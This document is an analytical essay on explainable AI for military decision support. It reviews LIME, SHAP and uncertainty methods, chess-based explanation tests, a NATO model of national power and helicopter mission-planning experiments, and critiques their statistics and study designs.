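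Dropout did better in a study of soil measurements described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where it gave wider and more reliable intervals than an alternative method for data from outside the training domain. Djupskås and colleagues also got a more sensible pattern by combining several networks trained from different random starting points, though this took more computation. Dropout therefore sometimes works, but a developer has to check it on cases the network has never seen. For a military aid, the developer would leave a whole type of operation out of the training data and see whether the reported uncertainty rises when the network is tested on it.

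### What the chess demonstration left untested

The demonstration had no participants, so nobody measured whether the three threats helped a player choose a better move. It could show that software can produce an explanation of this kind, which is a reasonable aim for a conference paper, but one position is not enough to show how often the explanations are good.

Govaers concedes that a strong player would see the threats unaided. The list of threats might therefore benefit only weaker players, who are less able to judge whether those threats justify the bishop move. An explanation can help someone reject bad advice only if it looks different when the advice is bad. If the network had recommended a blunder in the same position, the opponent's attacking moves would still have been there, and the list would probably have looked much the same.

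Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people. They deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, and it learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted it at first, and three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is evidence that explanations can expose a bad model. But the students saw no good model for comparison, so the experiment cannot rule out that explanations would have made them more suspicious of any classifier.

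In a second experiment, members of the public compared explanations from two text classifiers and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, although the worse classifier had scored higher on the usual test data. They could do this because they knew which words were relevant to the subject.

The chess paper also does not test whether the explanation was faithful, meaning that it describes what drove the network's output. The three attacks could be real without having influenced the recommendation. A simple check would have been to neutralise the listed threats, for example by moving the attacking pieces to harmless squares, and run the network again. If it still recommended the bishop move with the same confidence, the threats did not drive the recommendation. Repeating this with a few unlisted attacks would show how much any such change affects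 the output. Petsiuk and colleagues had already published a similar test for images, which removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls.

A year after the symposium, *Check Mate* (Mücke and Pfahler, 2022) proposed using chess to test explanation methods. For most real data nobody knows the correct explanation, but in chess it is often fairly clear which pieces matter, so researchers can check whether a method picks out those pieces. A mismatch is ambiguous, however, because the method may have described the network wrongly, or it may have correctly described a network that bases its moves on odd features.

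Some networks choose moves for odd reasons. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the 15-layer network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero by working out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When they steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

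If a network like this retreats a bishop because its last layers favour cautious moves, an explanation that lists the opponent's threats will be convincing but wrong. LIME and RISE would probably miss the real reason too, since they can show which pieces affected the output but not that the network had found a checkmate and then discarded it. Sandmann and colleagues studied a different network from Govaers's, and the reasons Govaers's network moved the bishop remain unknown.

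### Explanations built on impossible positions

Removing pieces also creates positions that could never occur in a game. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, encountered this problem with SHAP, another widely used method, which averages what a part adds across all combinations of the other parts. In the example with the queen and the knight, SHAP gives the same 0.35 and 0.25 as the equally weighted fit. When a removal produced an illegal position, Spinnato's program switched the side to move, and if the position was still illegal, the program scored it as a draw. The king cannot get a score because engines do not accept a board without one. In one of Spinnato's examples the best move is a king move, so the explanation leaves out the piece that matters most. The practical limit was around 14 pieces besides the kings, which took about five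 minutes on a laptop.

*Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* handles the king, which can't legally be removed from the board, by moving pieces to other squares as well as removing them. This version of LIME performed about as well as existing techniques on 102 puzzles.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) shows with a short proof that impossible inputs can do more harm than leaving gaps. If two models give identical answers on every input that obeys the rules of their domain, an explanation method that tries only such inputs must explain both models in the same way. A method that also tries inputs that break the rules can explain them differently, because the models may differ on those inputs. In chess, two networks that play identically in every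 legal position could receive different explanations because they react differently to impossible positions.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues then measured the effect on software that detects attacks on computer networks, which is much closer to military use than chess. Ordinary LIME creates impossible network traffic, such as a connection whose average value is above its maximum. In six of 12 combinations of model and dataset, ordinary LIME picked the same top features on every run, an overlap of 1.0. When the researchers changed the sampling so that the variants obeyed the rules, the overlap in those six cases fell to an average of 0.575. For comparison, two lists of five features overlap by 0.67 if they share four and 0.43 if they share three. The new version also drew its samples differently, so obeying the rules may not account for the whole drop.

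The same change affected faithfulness, which the researchers tested by replacing each method's top features with average values and checking whether the features it ranked higher mattered more to the model. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with a neural network, where the average fell from 0.28 to −0.07. SHAP's average for the neural networks fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

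### How stable and faithful the methods are

Other recent measurements of LIME vary widely with the model and the data. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues added small random changes to 30 records in a dataset on malnutrition in Madagascar. On a scale where 1 means the explanation did not change, LIME scored between 0.66 and 0.76 across six models. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) uses a different stability index for business decision aids and reports LIME scores from about 0.64 to 0.83.

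LIME is more consistent where the model is simple. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, found that LIME's explanations were very consistent over ten repeats for a fault-detection task with nearly linear models. For predictions of energy use, they varied more near the boundaries between building types. This is a drawback for decision support, since an officer probably needs reasons most in borderline cases.

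An explanation can be stable but uninformative. In Ralinirina and colleagues' study, SHAP had the highest stability score, 0.978, when it was applied to a model that almost always made predictions with near-total confidence. But for some records, SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero.

Faithfulness is at least as uneven. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares the order in which an explanation ranks features with their actual effect on the model. On a scale where random explanations score about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, LIME scored 0.711 on California house prices but only 0.313 on wine quality. SHAP did slightly worse on both, at 0.626 and 0.290. The wine data consist of 11 chemical measurements that tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which of them the model is using. Military data often have the same problem. Bridging vehicles,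 engineers and fuel trucks travel together, so an explanation may attribute a model's output to one of them when the model has learned from another.

Some of these problems can be reduced. An abstract on IBM Research's page for Tomsett and Kaplan's *Uncertainty-Aware situational understanding* (2019) describes a test of LIME on images of people with and without guns, in which averaging several explanations of the same image improved the method's sensitivity. Averaging reduces random variation, but not the error from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) addresses that error with a more flexible local model, which matched the original more closely than LIME did and varied less. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the many modified versions of LIME, notes that improving one property can make another worse. For example, using more samples takes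 more time, which a headquarters under attack may not have.

Researchers now also test whether written explanations are faithful to a model's decisions. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) tests the reasons that language models give for chess moves.

These tests can give conflicting results. The pathology review recommends checking whether the highlighted regions match those that experts have marked. Petsiuk and colleagues object to relying on this comparison because a model may use cues that no expert would, and an explanation that reveals those cues will score poorly. The three chess threats would presumably have scored very well when compared with experts' choices.

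Even tests that look only at the model can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Another invented chess position illustrates this for two of the measures. Two rooks attack the same square, so one is as good as both, and a bishop supports them. The threat score is 0.9 with the bishop and one or both rooks, 0.6 with one or both rooks but no bishop, and 0.4 with only the bishop. One explanation names the first rook as the most important piece, and another names the bishop.

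Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the piece named in the explanation is kept. The rook preserves 0.6 and the bishop 0.4, so the explanation that names the rook rates higher. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the named piece is removed. Removing the first rook leaves the score at 0.9 because the second rook does the same job, but removing the bishop lowers it to 0.6, so the explanation that names the bishop rates higher. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on the explanation's purpose. A commander who wants to know which piece to eliminate needs comprehensiveness, while one who wants to know whether a single confirmed sighting is enough to justify the warning needs sufficiency. A contract that requires only "faithful explanations" would leave the choice of measure to the supplier.

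## Different models for different levels of command

The chess explanation was the same for every reader. Hodicky, Kucuk and Rique work at NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future forces and methods. At the STO's modelling and simulation symposium in 2022, they argued, by contrast, that different levels of NATO need different explanations of the same data. They distinguished three levels. The North Atlantic Council is the alliance's highest political body, where representatives of the member countries decide by consensus. The strategic commands turn its decisions into military direction, and operational headquarters plan and run campaigns.

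The premise is plausible. If the question is whether a nation could contribute to a difficult mission, an ambassador on the Council probably wants a yes or no and the main reason for it. A planner at the operational level wants to know whether the nation has tanker aircraft. The German analysts similarly distinguished their own needs from those of their commanders. Allied Command Transformation has kept working on decision aids for this political-military level. The agenda of a briefing by Banks (2024), *Insights from NATO Learning, M&S, and Decision Making Programmes*, included an update on its programme.

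### Thirty-one nations and a secret formula

The data cover 31 nations. The 23 inputs for each nation are two financial indicators and colour ratings for 21 military capabilities, which the team turned into numbers. The models use these inputs to predict a published "power index".

If red becomes 1, amber 2 and green 3, a linear model gives the step from red to amber the same weight as the step from amber to green. For air defence, the first step might be the difference between having none and having some, which could matter far more than the second.

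The index comes from Global Firepower, a website that ranks the world's armed forces. Its 2026 edition covers 145 countries and uses more than 60 factors, and a lower score means a stronger country, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines steadies in Military Strength Index*. Because the formula is secret, the models approximate the output of another black box, and an accurate model will also reproduce the index's mistakes. A large weight on a capability means that nations with that capability tend to score well on the index, not that they are likely to win a war.

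A single number probably cannot measure national power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that international relations scholars have long used such composites to study the balance of power among states, with only mixed success. If the secret formula counts defence spending, as it very likely does, the result is also partly circular, because a model that gives a large weight to a financial indicator has partly rediscovered an ingredient of the index.

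A threshold of 0.2659 then labels each nation fit or unfit. If the team kept Global Firepower's scale, this is a demanding standard, since the Philippines ranks 41st in the world with a score of 0.6993. The label also hides how far a nation is from the threshold. Nations at 0.265 and 0.267 get opposite labels despite being practically identical, and an ambassador who sees only "unfit" can't tell whether a nation scored 0.27 or 2.7.

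### Four models

The team used 20 nations to train its models and kept 11 to test them. The baseline is a neural network, which gives a prediction without readable reasons. With 23 inputs, even a small network with one hidden layer of ten units has 251 adjustable numbers, more than twelve for each training nation.

The other three models are simpler. They use either the individual capabilities or capabilities grouped into domains. (An "air" domain, for example, might combine fighters, transport aircraft and tankers.) A linear model of this kind predicts the index as

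*ŷ* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …,

where each *x* is an input and each *w* is its weight. The user reads the weights. With individual capabilities there are up to 23 of them, which suits someone who has to find out what a force lacks. With domains there are only a handful, which is about as much as a Council meeting could discuss.

### Twenty nations cannot fix 23 weights

The detailed version has 24 unknowns (the 23 weights and the constant *b*) but only 20 training nations to determine them. Without a further constraint, infinitely many sets of weights fit those nations equally well.

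A smaller invented case shows the consequences. Two nations in the training data have ratings for air, sea and cyber forces, and an overall score where higher is better. Nation A is rated 3, 1 and 2 and scores 7. Nation B is rated 1, 3 and 2 and scores 5. A third nation, C, is rated 2 in all three and wants to know whether to spend money on raising its cyber rating to 3.

| Weights for air, sea, cyber | Nation A | Nation B | Nation C now | Nation C with better cyber forces |
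|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 3, 2, −2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

All four models fit the training nations perfectly and give the same result for nation C as it stands. But under the first model the investment is useless, under the second it is excellent, and under the third it makes the country weaker. The data don't favour any of these answers over the others.

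Testing on new nations may not reveal the problem. Nation C's cyber rating is the average of its air and sea ratings, like A's and B's, and every model in the table predicts the same score for a nation that follows this pattern. Real capabilities also tend to rise together, because rich countries can afford more of everything. A model could therefore predict unseen nations quite well and still have meaningless weights. The weights matter most when someone asks, as a planner would want to, what would happen if a nation changed only one capability.

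Software can still return a single answer by adding a constraint. Weka, the free machine-learning package that the team used, by default adds a small penalty for large weights to its linear regression. It minimises

Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + λΣ*w*²,

with λ set to 0.00000001. A penalty this small barely affects how well the model fits, but it breaks ties. In the invented case it would choose the last row, whose squared weights add up to 3.5, against 5, 5 and 17 for the others. The user would see a cyber weight of 1 and might well approve the investment, although that number comes from the software's preference for small weights.

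Weka also drops some inputs by default, and a reader will naturally conclude that a dropped input does not matter. That conclusion may be wrong, because the first row of the table leaves out cyber and the second leaves out sea, yet both fit perfectly. The NATO paper does not report which settings the team used.

With five domains, two financial indicators and a constant, the domain models would have eight unknowns for 20 nations, and normally one best set of weights. The weights would still be imprecise. If two domain scores have a correlation of 0.9, and neither is correlated with the other inputs, the uncertainty in their weights is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Even so, the model with the least detail probably has the most trustworthy weights, which is a problem for a scheme meant to give planners more detail than ambassadors.

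### What eleven test nations can show

The test set has 11 nations, so each one counts for nine percentage points of accuracy. Even if a model labelled all 11 correctly, its true accuracy could be much lower, since a model that is right 76% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts.

Comparing two models is harder still. On a standard test of paired results, one model would have to be right about at least six nations that the other got wrong, with no cases of the reverse, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A gap of one or two nations between the neural network and a simpler model could easily be due to chance.

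The team could have got more out of the same data by training on 30 nations, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each of the 31. That would nearly triple the number of test cases. The detailed linear model would also have 30 nations from which to estimate its 24 unknowns, which is enough in principle for a unique answer but too few for a reliable one.

### Explaining the data instead of the network

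The simple models are separate models of the same data, not explanations of the neural network. Developers train a global surrogate on the black box's predictions, as the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes. The NATO team trained its linear models on the power index itself, so these models do not necessarily reflect what the network does.

Suppose the network predicts 0.30 for a nation, which it labels "unfit", and the linear model predicts 0.24, which it labels "fit". An officer who takes the label from one model and the reasons from the other will give the Council reasons that support the opposite label.

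Agreement between the models would not be enough either. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that includes race could imitate the scores even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. In the NATO data, a network that relies on armoured forces and a linear model that relies on the defence budget could likewise agree about nearly every nation.

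Developers could have trained a real surrogate on thousands of cases instead of 20, because the network will score any nation they invent. The surrogate's weights would then have been unique. However faithfully they described the network, it had itself learned from only 20 nations. Many of the invented nations would also have been absurd, such as one with excellent aircraft carriers and almost no budget, which raises the same difficulty as the impossible chess positions.

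### Three models or three views of one

Another risk of giving each level its own model is that the models may disagree. The Council's model might label a nation fit while the planners' model labels it unfit. Someone would then have to account for the difference between the two models' explanations, probably during a crisis.

A single additive model avoids this. Suppose a nation's fighters add 3 points to its score, its transport aircraft subtract 2 and its ships add 1. The planner sees all three figures, the strategic command sees plus 1 for air and plus 1 for sea, and the Council sees a total of 2 and the resulting label. The views can't contradict each other, because each higher view adds up figures from the one below. The strategic command's view does hide the transport shortage, because the fighters' score offsets it, so a commander should be able to break the air figure down into its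 parts. This keeps the useful part of the team's premise, that people at different levels need different amounts of detail, without training a separate model for each level.

The premise that each level of command needs a different display is a claim about people, so a model's accuracy score cannot support it. A direct test would have Council staff, strategic staff and operational planners use each other's displays as well as their own. It would then compare how many of the model's errors each group caught with each display. If Council staff caught as many errors with the planners' display as with their own, there would be little need for tailoring.

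### The case for a readable model from the start

If a simple model predicts as well as the network, there seems to be little reason to use the network. Rudin's 2018 paper makes this argument about black-box models in general. It argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and that any other explanation is sometimes wrong. For structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of capability ratings, Rudin finds that complex models often have no significant advantage over simpler ones. A model with three rules about age and number of past crimes predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

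The three rules also create fewer opportunities for clerical errors. If people entering the data get 1% of items wrong, as in Rudin's example, more than half of the 130-item forms contain at least one error. With 23 items per nation, about a fifth of the forms would contain an error, or six of the 31 nations' forms.

Rudin adds that users often have to combine a score with information outside the database. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and judges may not know this. The 23 inputs in the NATO data do not include a government's willingness to fight. A list of the inputs would reveal that omission for a black box too, but a readable model also shows how much each input counts, which gives the user some idea of how far to adjust the result.

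In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. When outcomes are noisy, many different models fit about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. A large enough collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. The argument is weaker when the inputs determine the answer, as in recognizing whether a photograph contains a chair, and neural networks dominate such tasks.

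The power index comes from a fixed formula with more than 60 factors, but the models use only 23 inputs. Two nations with identical ratings on those inputs can therefore have different scores. For the models this difference is noise, even though the formula itself has none, so Rudin's argument probably applies.

Because of the same effect, no single readable model is a reliable guide to which factors matter. The four sets of weights in the table are a small example of the Rashomon effect. A model's calculation can be fully visible, which satisfies NATO's explainability principle on paper, while its cyber weight remains arbitrary. Rudin points out that researchers can now list all the good models of some types, such as small decision trees. A NATO decision aid could use such a list to show the range of plausible weights. In the invented case, nation C could see from a range of −2 to 2 that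 it should not base its spending on the model.

### The accuracy comparison that would decide

The best recent template for such a comparison comes from medicine. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared ten models on survey data from 442,067 Americans. The readable one was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs. The researchers measured the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not, and they decided in advance that a loss of up to 0.005 on this measure would not count. The readable model scored 0.8430 and the best black box 0.8440. The readable model took a tenth of a second to assess 88,413 people, while that black box needed 19 minutes.

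The study shows a risk of using single thresholds like 0.2659. With one threshold for everyone, the readable model detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Editing the curves and adjusting the baseline for each sex nearly closed the gap. Separate thresholds did equally well and also worked for a black-box model. Using one threshold for large and small nations might produce a similar gap in detection.

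But modeling 442,067 people is very different from modeling 31 nations, and the strongest evidence against Rudin comes from small samples. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested opaque models pretrained on large collections of mostly artificial tables. One task was to predict how much of a loan a bank loses when the borrower defaults. With 130 cases, the best pretrained model explained 45% of the variation, compared with 17% for linear regression. The pretrained models' advantage over conventional methods shrank as the amount of data grew.

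This is weaker evidence for black boxes than it seems. An ordinary neural network trained from scratch has only the 20 nations to learn from, whereas even the smallest samples in the credit study had 100 cases. Linear regression is also a weak baseline, since Rudin considers purely linear models too simple for many problems. On a related task, the leading pretrained model underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, while logistic regression was almost unbiased. A similar bias in the power index could put nations on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

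There is also no single readable model to compare them with. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas generally did best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories. A team predicting the index could start with those two, but a team predicting only "fit" or "unfit" would have to try several methods.

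For the NATO data, a fair comparison would include the domain model, an additive model with curves, a small decision tree, the neural network and a pretrained model. It should also include a rule that uses only the defence budget, to test whether the 21 ratings improve the predictions. All of them would predict the same left-out nations, and the team would decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for readability. If the best readable model came within that margin, there would be no reason to keep the black box. If a black box were clearly more accurate, the team could use it with a real surrogate and report how often the two agreed.

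There may be too few nations to show which model is more accurate. If two models disagree about a fifth of nations and are equally accurate overall, the difference in their measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points with 11 test nations and 16 points with 31. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 300 nations, twice as many as Global Firepower ranks. Comparing predicted scores instead of labels would help, because scores distinguish near misses from large errors. If the models still can't be separated on accuracy, the readable one is the better choice because staff can check its arithmetic and argue about its weights.

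## A Dutch experiment on how much explanation a helicopter mission planner needs

A paper by Sewnath and Crijnen of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, from a 2021 STO symposium, is about a helicopter mission planner who has to find places to land near a target. Sewnath and Crijnen had the same people work with four different amounts of detail and recorded what they did, whereas the NATO team decided in advance how much detail each level of command should see.

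### The task and the four interfaces

Participants chose two landing zones that met limits on slope, area, width, land type and distance. On a steep slope, a helicopter can tip over or hit the ground with its rotor. The zone needs enough area for all the aircraft and enough width for their rotors to clear the trees. A marsh may not bear a helicopter's weight, and troops who land far from the target must carry heavy loads a long way.

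Software can check every field on a map against such limits much faster than a person can. In this experiment it used a rule-based score that gave each feature a weight, and it learned nothing from data. The "AI" was therefore closer to the readable models Rudin recommends than to a neural network. It was easy to explain accurately because an interface could show the actual calculation instead of an approximation like LIME's.

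The four interfaces gave participants progressively more to see and do. The names in this table are descriptive labels.

| Interface | What it offered | A question it helps a planner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour map | Colours only | Which zones does the system favour? |
| Labelled map | Labels with the underlying features | Why does it favour this zone? |
| Sliders | Sliders for the key features | What if I accept a steeper slope? |
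| Full control | Control over every feature and its weight | What if distance matters more than slope? |

The last column suggests that these explanations differ in kind as well as amount. Liao and colleagues likewise do not rank their four families of explanation by amount. They also separate "what if?" from two related questions: what would have to change to get a different answer, and how much could change without altering the answer. A planner can explore all three with a slider, but a label mostly helps with "why?".

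In an invented example, the system rates two fields only on slope and distance, with 10 as the best rating. The north field gets 9 for slope and 4 for distance, and the south field gets 5 and 9. With equal weights, the north field scores 6.5 and the south field 7.0, so the colour map might well show both in the same green. The labelled map shows that the north field is flat and the south field is close. With full control, a planner who knows that rain has made the slopes slippery can raise the weight on slope to 70%, which gives the north field 7.5 and the south field 6.2. The planner could also find out that the north field ranks first once slope carries more than about 56% of the weight, so a small change from equal weights is enough to reverse the original ranking.

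### Eight participants, none of them planners

The experiment had eight participants with a mean age of 25.4, and none of them planned missions professionally. Everyone used all four interfaces, in random order, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They also filled in scales for acceptance, trust and situational awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The researchers recorded decision times, correct choices and a measure called score deviation.

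Having everyone use every interface is sensible in such a small study, because some people are slow and careful with any software and this design compares them with themselves. However, people usually get better at a task as they repeat it. Random ordering spreads this benefit evenly across the interfaces in a large group, but not reliably in a group of eight. The chance that at least six of the eight used full control after the sliders is about one in seven, and if they did, practice would have favoured full control. Fixing the orders in advance, so that each interface came first, second, third and last equally often, would have avoided this.

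### Slowest in the middle

Participants took longest with the labelled map, averaging 3 minutes and 47 seconds, even though another interface showed more detail. Reading time alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The labelled map was probably slowest because it gave people facts without helping them use them. Comparing a dozen fields on five features means keeping 60 values in view, while a slider removes the unsuitable fields in a second or two.

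Participants chose correctly 7 percentage points more often with full control than with the sliders. As the interfaces gained more controls, participants looked more at the controls and less at the map. Sewnath and Crijnen concluded that more information and control raise both trust and performance.

The shift in gaze shows that people used the controls and did not simply accept the colours, but it also meant they spent less time looking at the map, which may show things that the score ignores. An experienced planner might notice, for example, a village under the approach route or a single road that would let the opponent reach the zone quickly. The eye tracker can show that participants looked at the map less, but not whether they missed anything there. The researchers could have tested this by adding a hazard to the map that did not affect the score and counting how many people noticed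 it with each interface.

### What score deviation measures

A count of correct choices treats all mistakes alike, while score deviation measures how many points off a participant was on the system's score. A participant who is off by 2 points and one who is off by 35 may both count as wrong, but the first has probably grasped roughly how the system rates a field and the second has not.

This measure reflects understanding better than a trust rating does. To keep the deviation small in a hard case, a participant needs some idea of how slope, width and distance combine into a score. A participant can agree with a statement like "I trust this system" while completely misunderstanding the score, or may understand it well and still rate it low on trust because its weights seem foolish.

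The measure is also limited because people can get a small deviation by following the colours without understanding them. Having them predict how the system will rate a field they have not seen would test understanding more directly.

Score deviation also treats the system's score as the correct answer. Suppose power lines cross the top-rated field and the score does not account for them. A professional planner would reject the field and be marked down for it, while a novice who accepted it would get a perfect result. So the measure shows whether people understand the system, but not whether they can tell when it is wrong. Under full control, participants could also change the weights and therefore the score. Their results can be compared with those from the other interfaces only if the same fixed weights are used for everyone.

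### How far the results support the conclusion

Sewnath and Crijnen report no inferential statistics, which would show how easily chance could have produced a difference. If each participant chose two zones once with each interface, there were 16 choices per interface, and each accounted for 6.25 percentage points. The interface with full control over the sliders would then have led by about one choice.

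More rounds per interface would have helped, but the experiment would have needed many. If people choose correctly about 80% of the time, a 7-point gap exceeds the usual 95% margin of error only after about 250 independent choices with each interface. Testing the same people on both interfaces lowers that number somewhat, but having only eight participants raises it, because repeated choices by one person are not independent.

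The average decision times are also sensitive to a single participant. If one of the eight had taken four minutes longer with the labelled map, its average would have risen by 30 seconds. A simple test would have been to count how many participants were slower with the labelled map than with the sliders. If the two interfaces were equally fast, all eight participants would be slower with the same one less than 1% of the time, and at least seven would be about 7% of the time. Four interfaces allow six such comparisons, and after correcting for that, only a result shared by all eight participants would be convincing.

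The experiment increased information, explanation and control together, so even a larger sample would not separate their effects. If people do better with sliders than with the colour map, it could be because they can see the slope, understand why a field is green, or remove unsuitable fields quickly. A supplier could not use the results to decide which of the three to build.

The colour map also did not show the slope, although participants had to respect a limit on it, so they could only guess or rely on the colour. Any advantage of the other interfaces over the colour map therefore partly reflects this missing information. The comparison between the sliders and full control is more informative, and the difference there was 7 points.

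A better design would display the slope, area, width, land type and distance of every field in all conditions. It would then vary two things separately: whether the screen shows how the score came about, and whether people can adjust it. This also makes four interfaces, so it would be no more work for the participants:

| | Cannot adjust the score | Can adjust the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score without reasons | Facts only | Facts and control |
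| Score with reasons | Facts and explanation | All three |

The difference between the rows would show the effect of explanation, and the difference between the columns would show the effect of control.

The finding on trust is also weaker because the researchers did not compare the ratings with the system's reliability. All four interfaces presumably used the same scoring rules, so a more detailed display did not make the system more reliable. Higher trust was an improvement only if people had trusted the score too little before. Full control complicates this further, since people who set the weights themselves are partly rating their own judgement.

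### Pilots who preferred the display that misled them

*Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which eight qualified helicopter pilots flew between targets in a simulator at Delft University of Technology while avoiding bad weather. The pilots used three displays. The first was a plain map. The second, an advisory display, drew a recommended route on the map. The third showed the range of possible routes and the extra distance they would take, and left the choice to the pilot.

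The two more advanced displays were deliberately limited to routes with a single turn, although a route with two turns through a gap in the weather was sometimes shorter. They also failed to detect some bad weather that appeared during the flight. The pilots encountered 16 situations of these two kinds with each display. They chose the best route in 14 with the plain map, 14 with the range of routes, and only 6 with the advisory display.

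The pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory display, even when the recommended route visibly crossed the new bad weather. None flew into the weather, but half kept to the suggested side and took a longer way round. Most did not realise they had made a worse decision.

The advisory display helped when conditions matched what its designers had planned for. On the course without unexpected weather, no pilot using it overestimated how far the fuel would last. Pilots made four such overestimates with the plain map and five with the range of routes. A trial limited to these conditions could have provided good evidence for recommending the display.

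Friesen and colleagues also warn against asking people to rate their own situational awareness, because people cannot rate what they have not noticed. A pilot following a clearly drawn route can feel well informed without knowing that a shorter one exists. This objection also applies to the landing-zone experiment if its scale asked participants how well they understood the situation. A more objective method is to pause the task, hide the screen and ask questions such as which of two fields is steeper.

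In the Delft experiment, a display of possible routes gave pilots more information and let them try out turning points, much as sliders let a planner try out limits. Yet they made no better decisions with it than with the plain map, which, unlike the Dutch colour map, already showed everything they needed to find a good route. This supports the suspicion that some of the gain in the landing-zone experiment came from supplying missing facts. However, the Delft pilots also had to fly the helicopter by hand, so they had less attention to spare for exploring options than someone planning at a desk.

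Eight participants are enough to detect a very large effect. When a two-turn route was available, all eight pilots found it with the plain map, but only two found it with the advisory display. Friesen and colleagues used statistical tests suited to small samples and found that this difference was too large to put down to chance, though smaller differences in the same experiment could have been. Similar tests would have shown which of the landing-zone results were unlikely to be due to chance.

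### Can explanations give people too much to read?

The landing-zone experiment shows little sign of information overload, a common worry among designers, in which people receive more information than they can process and make slower or worse decisions. Participants did slightly better with full control than with the sliders, and they were slowest with a moderate amount of information. The small sample makes this weak evidence, but larger studies have found broadly similar results.

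*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency, which here means showing what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. About half of the experiments had a military setting. Of those that reported mental workload, two found that more transparency increased it, and the rest found no change or a reduction. Effects on performance were mixed, although the overall trend was favourable.

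The experiments in the review share some of the landing-zone study's weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 used people without expertise in the field, mostly students or members of the public. All 17 added information cumulatively, which makes it hard to tell which addition helped. Van de Merwe and colleagues also describe an experiment in which transparency improved situational awareness on an objective test but not on a self-rating scale, which may measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than the awareness itself.

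More information can even save time. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people took an average of 13.5 seconds to make correct decisions with high transparency and 18.0 seconds with medium transparency. They also rated their workload lower with high transparency (53.0 versus 57.6 out of 100), while their trust depended on the aid's reliability, not its transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found that with more transparency, people made correct decisions faster, had a lower workload, and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

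Displays like these can save time when they show intermediate results that users would otherwise have to work out. The labelled map would have slowed people down if it left them to combine the numbers themselves. Several of the Delft pilots had a similar complaint about the display of possible routes. One said it offered a lot of information, "but you must calculate and do too much".

Written explanations can also take time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by language models. Persuasive ones made response times longer and more variable without improving accuracy. People relied on the AI's predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. In one experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, higher workload was attributed to the amount of text people had to read.

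A headquarters needs to know how much planners' decision times vary, as well as the average, because it has to allow for slow decisions. Suppose that planners take 3 minutes and 47 seconds on average and that their times follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 30 seconds, 95% of decisions are ready within about 4 minutes and 36 seconds. With a standard deviation of two minutes, the headquarters has to allow just over 7 minutes for the same share of decisions.

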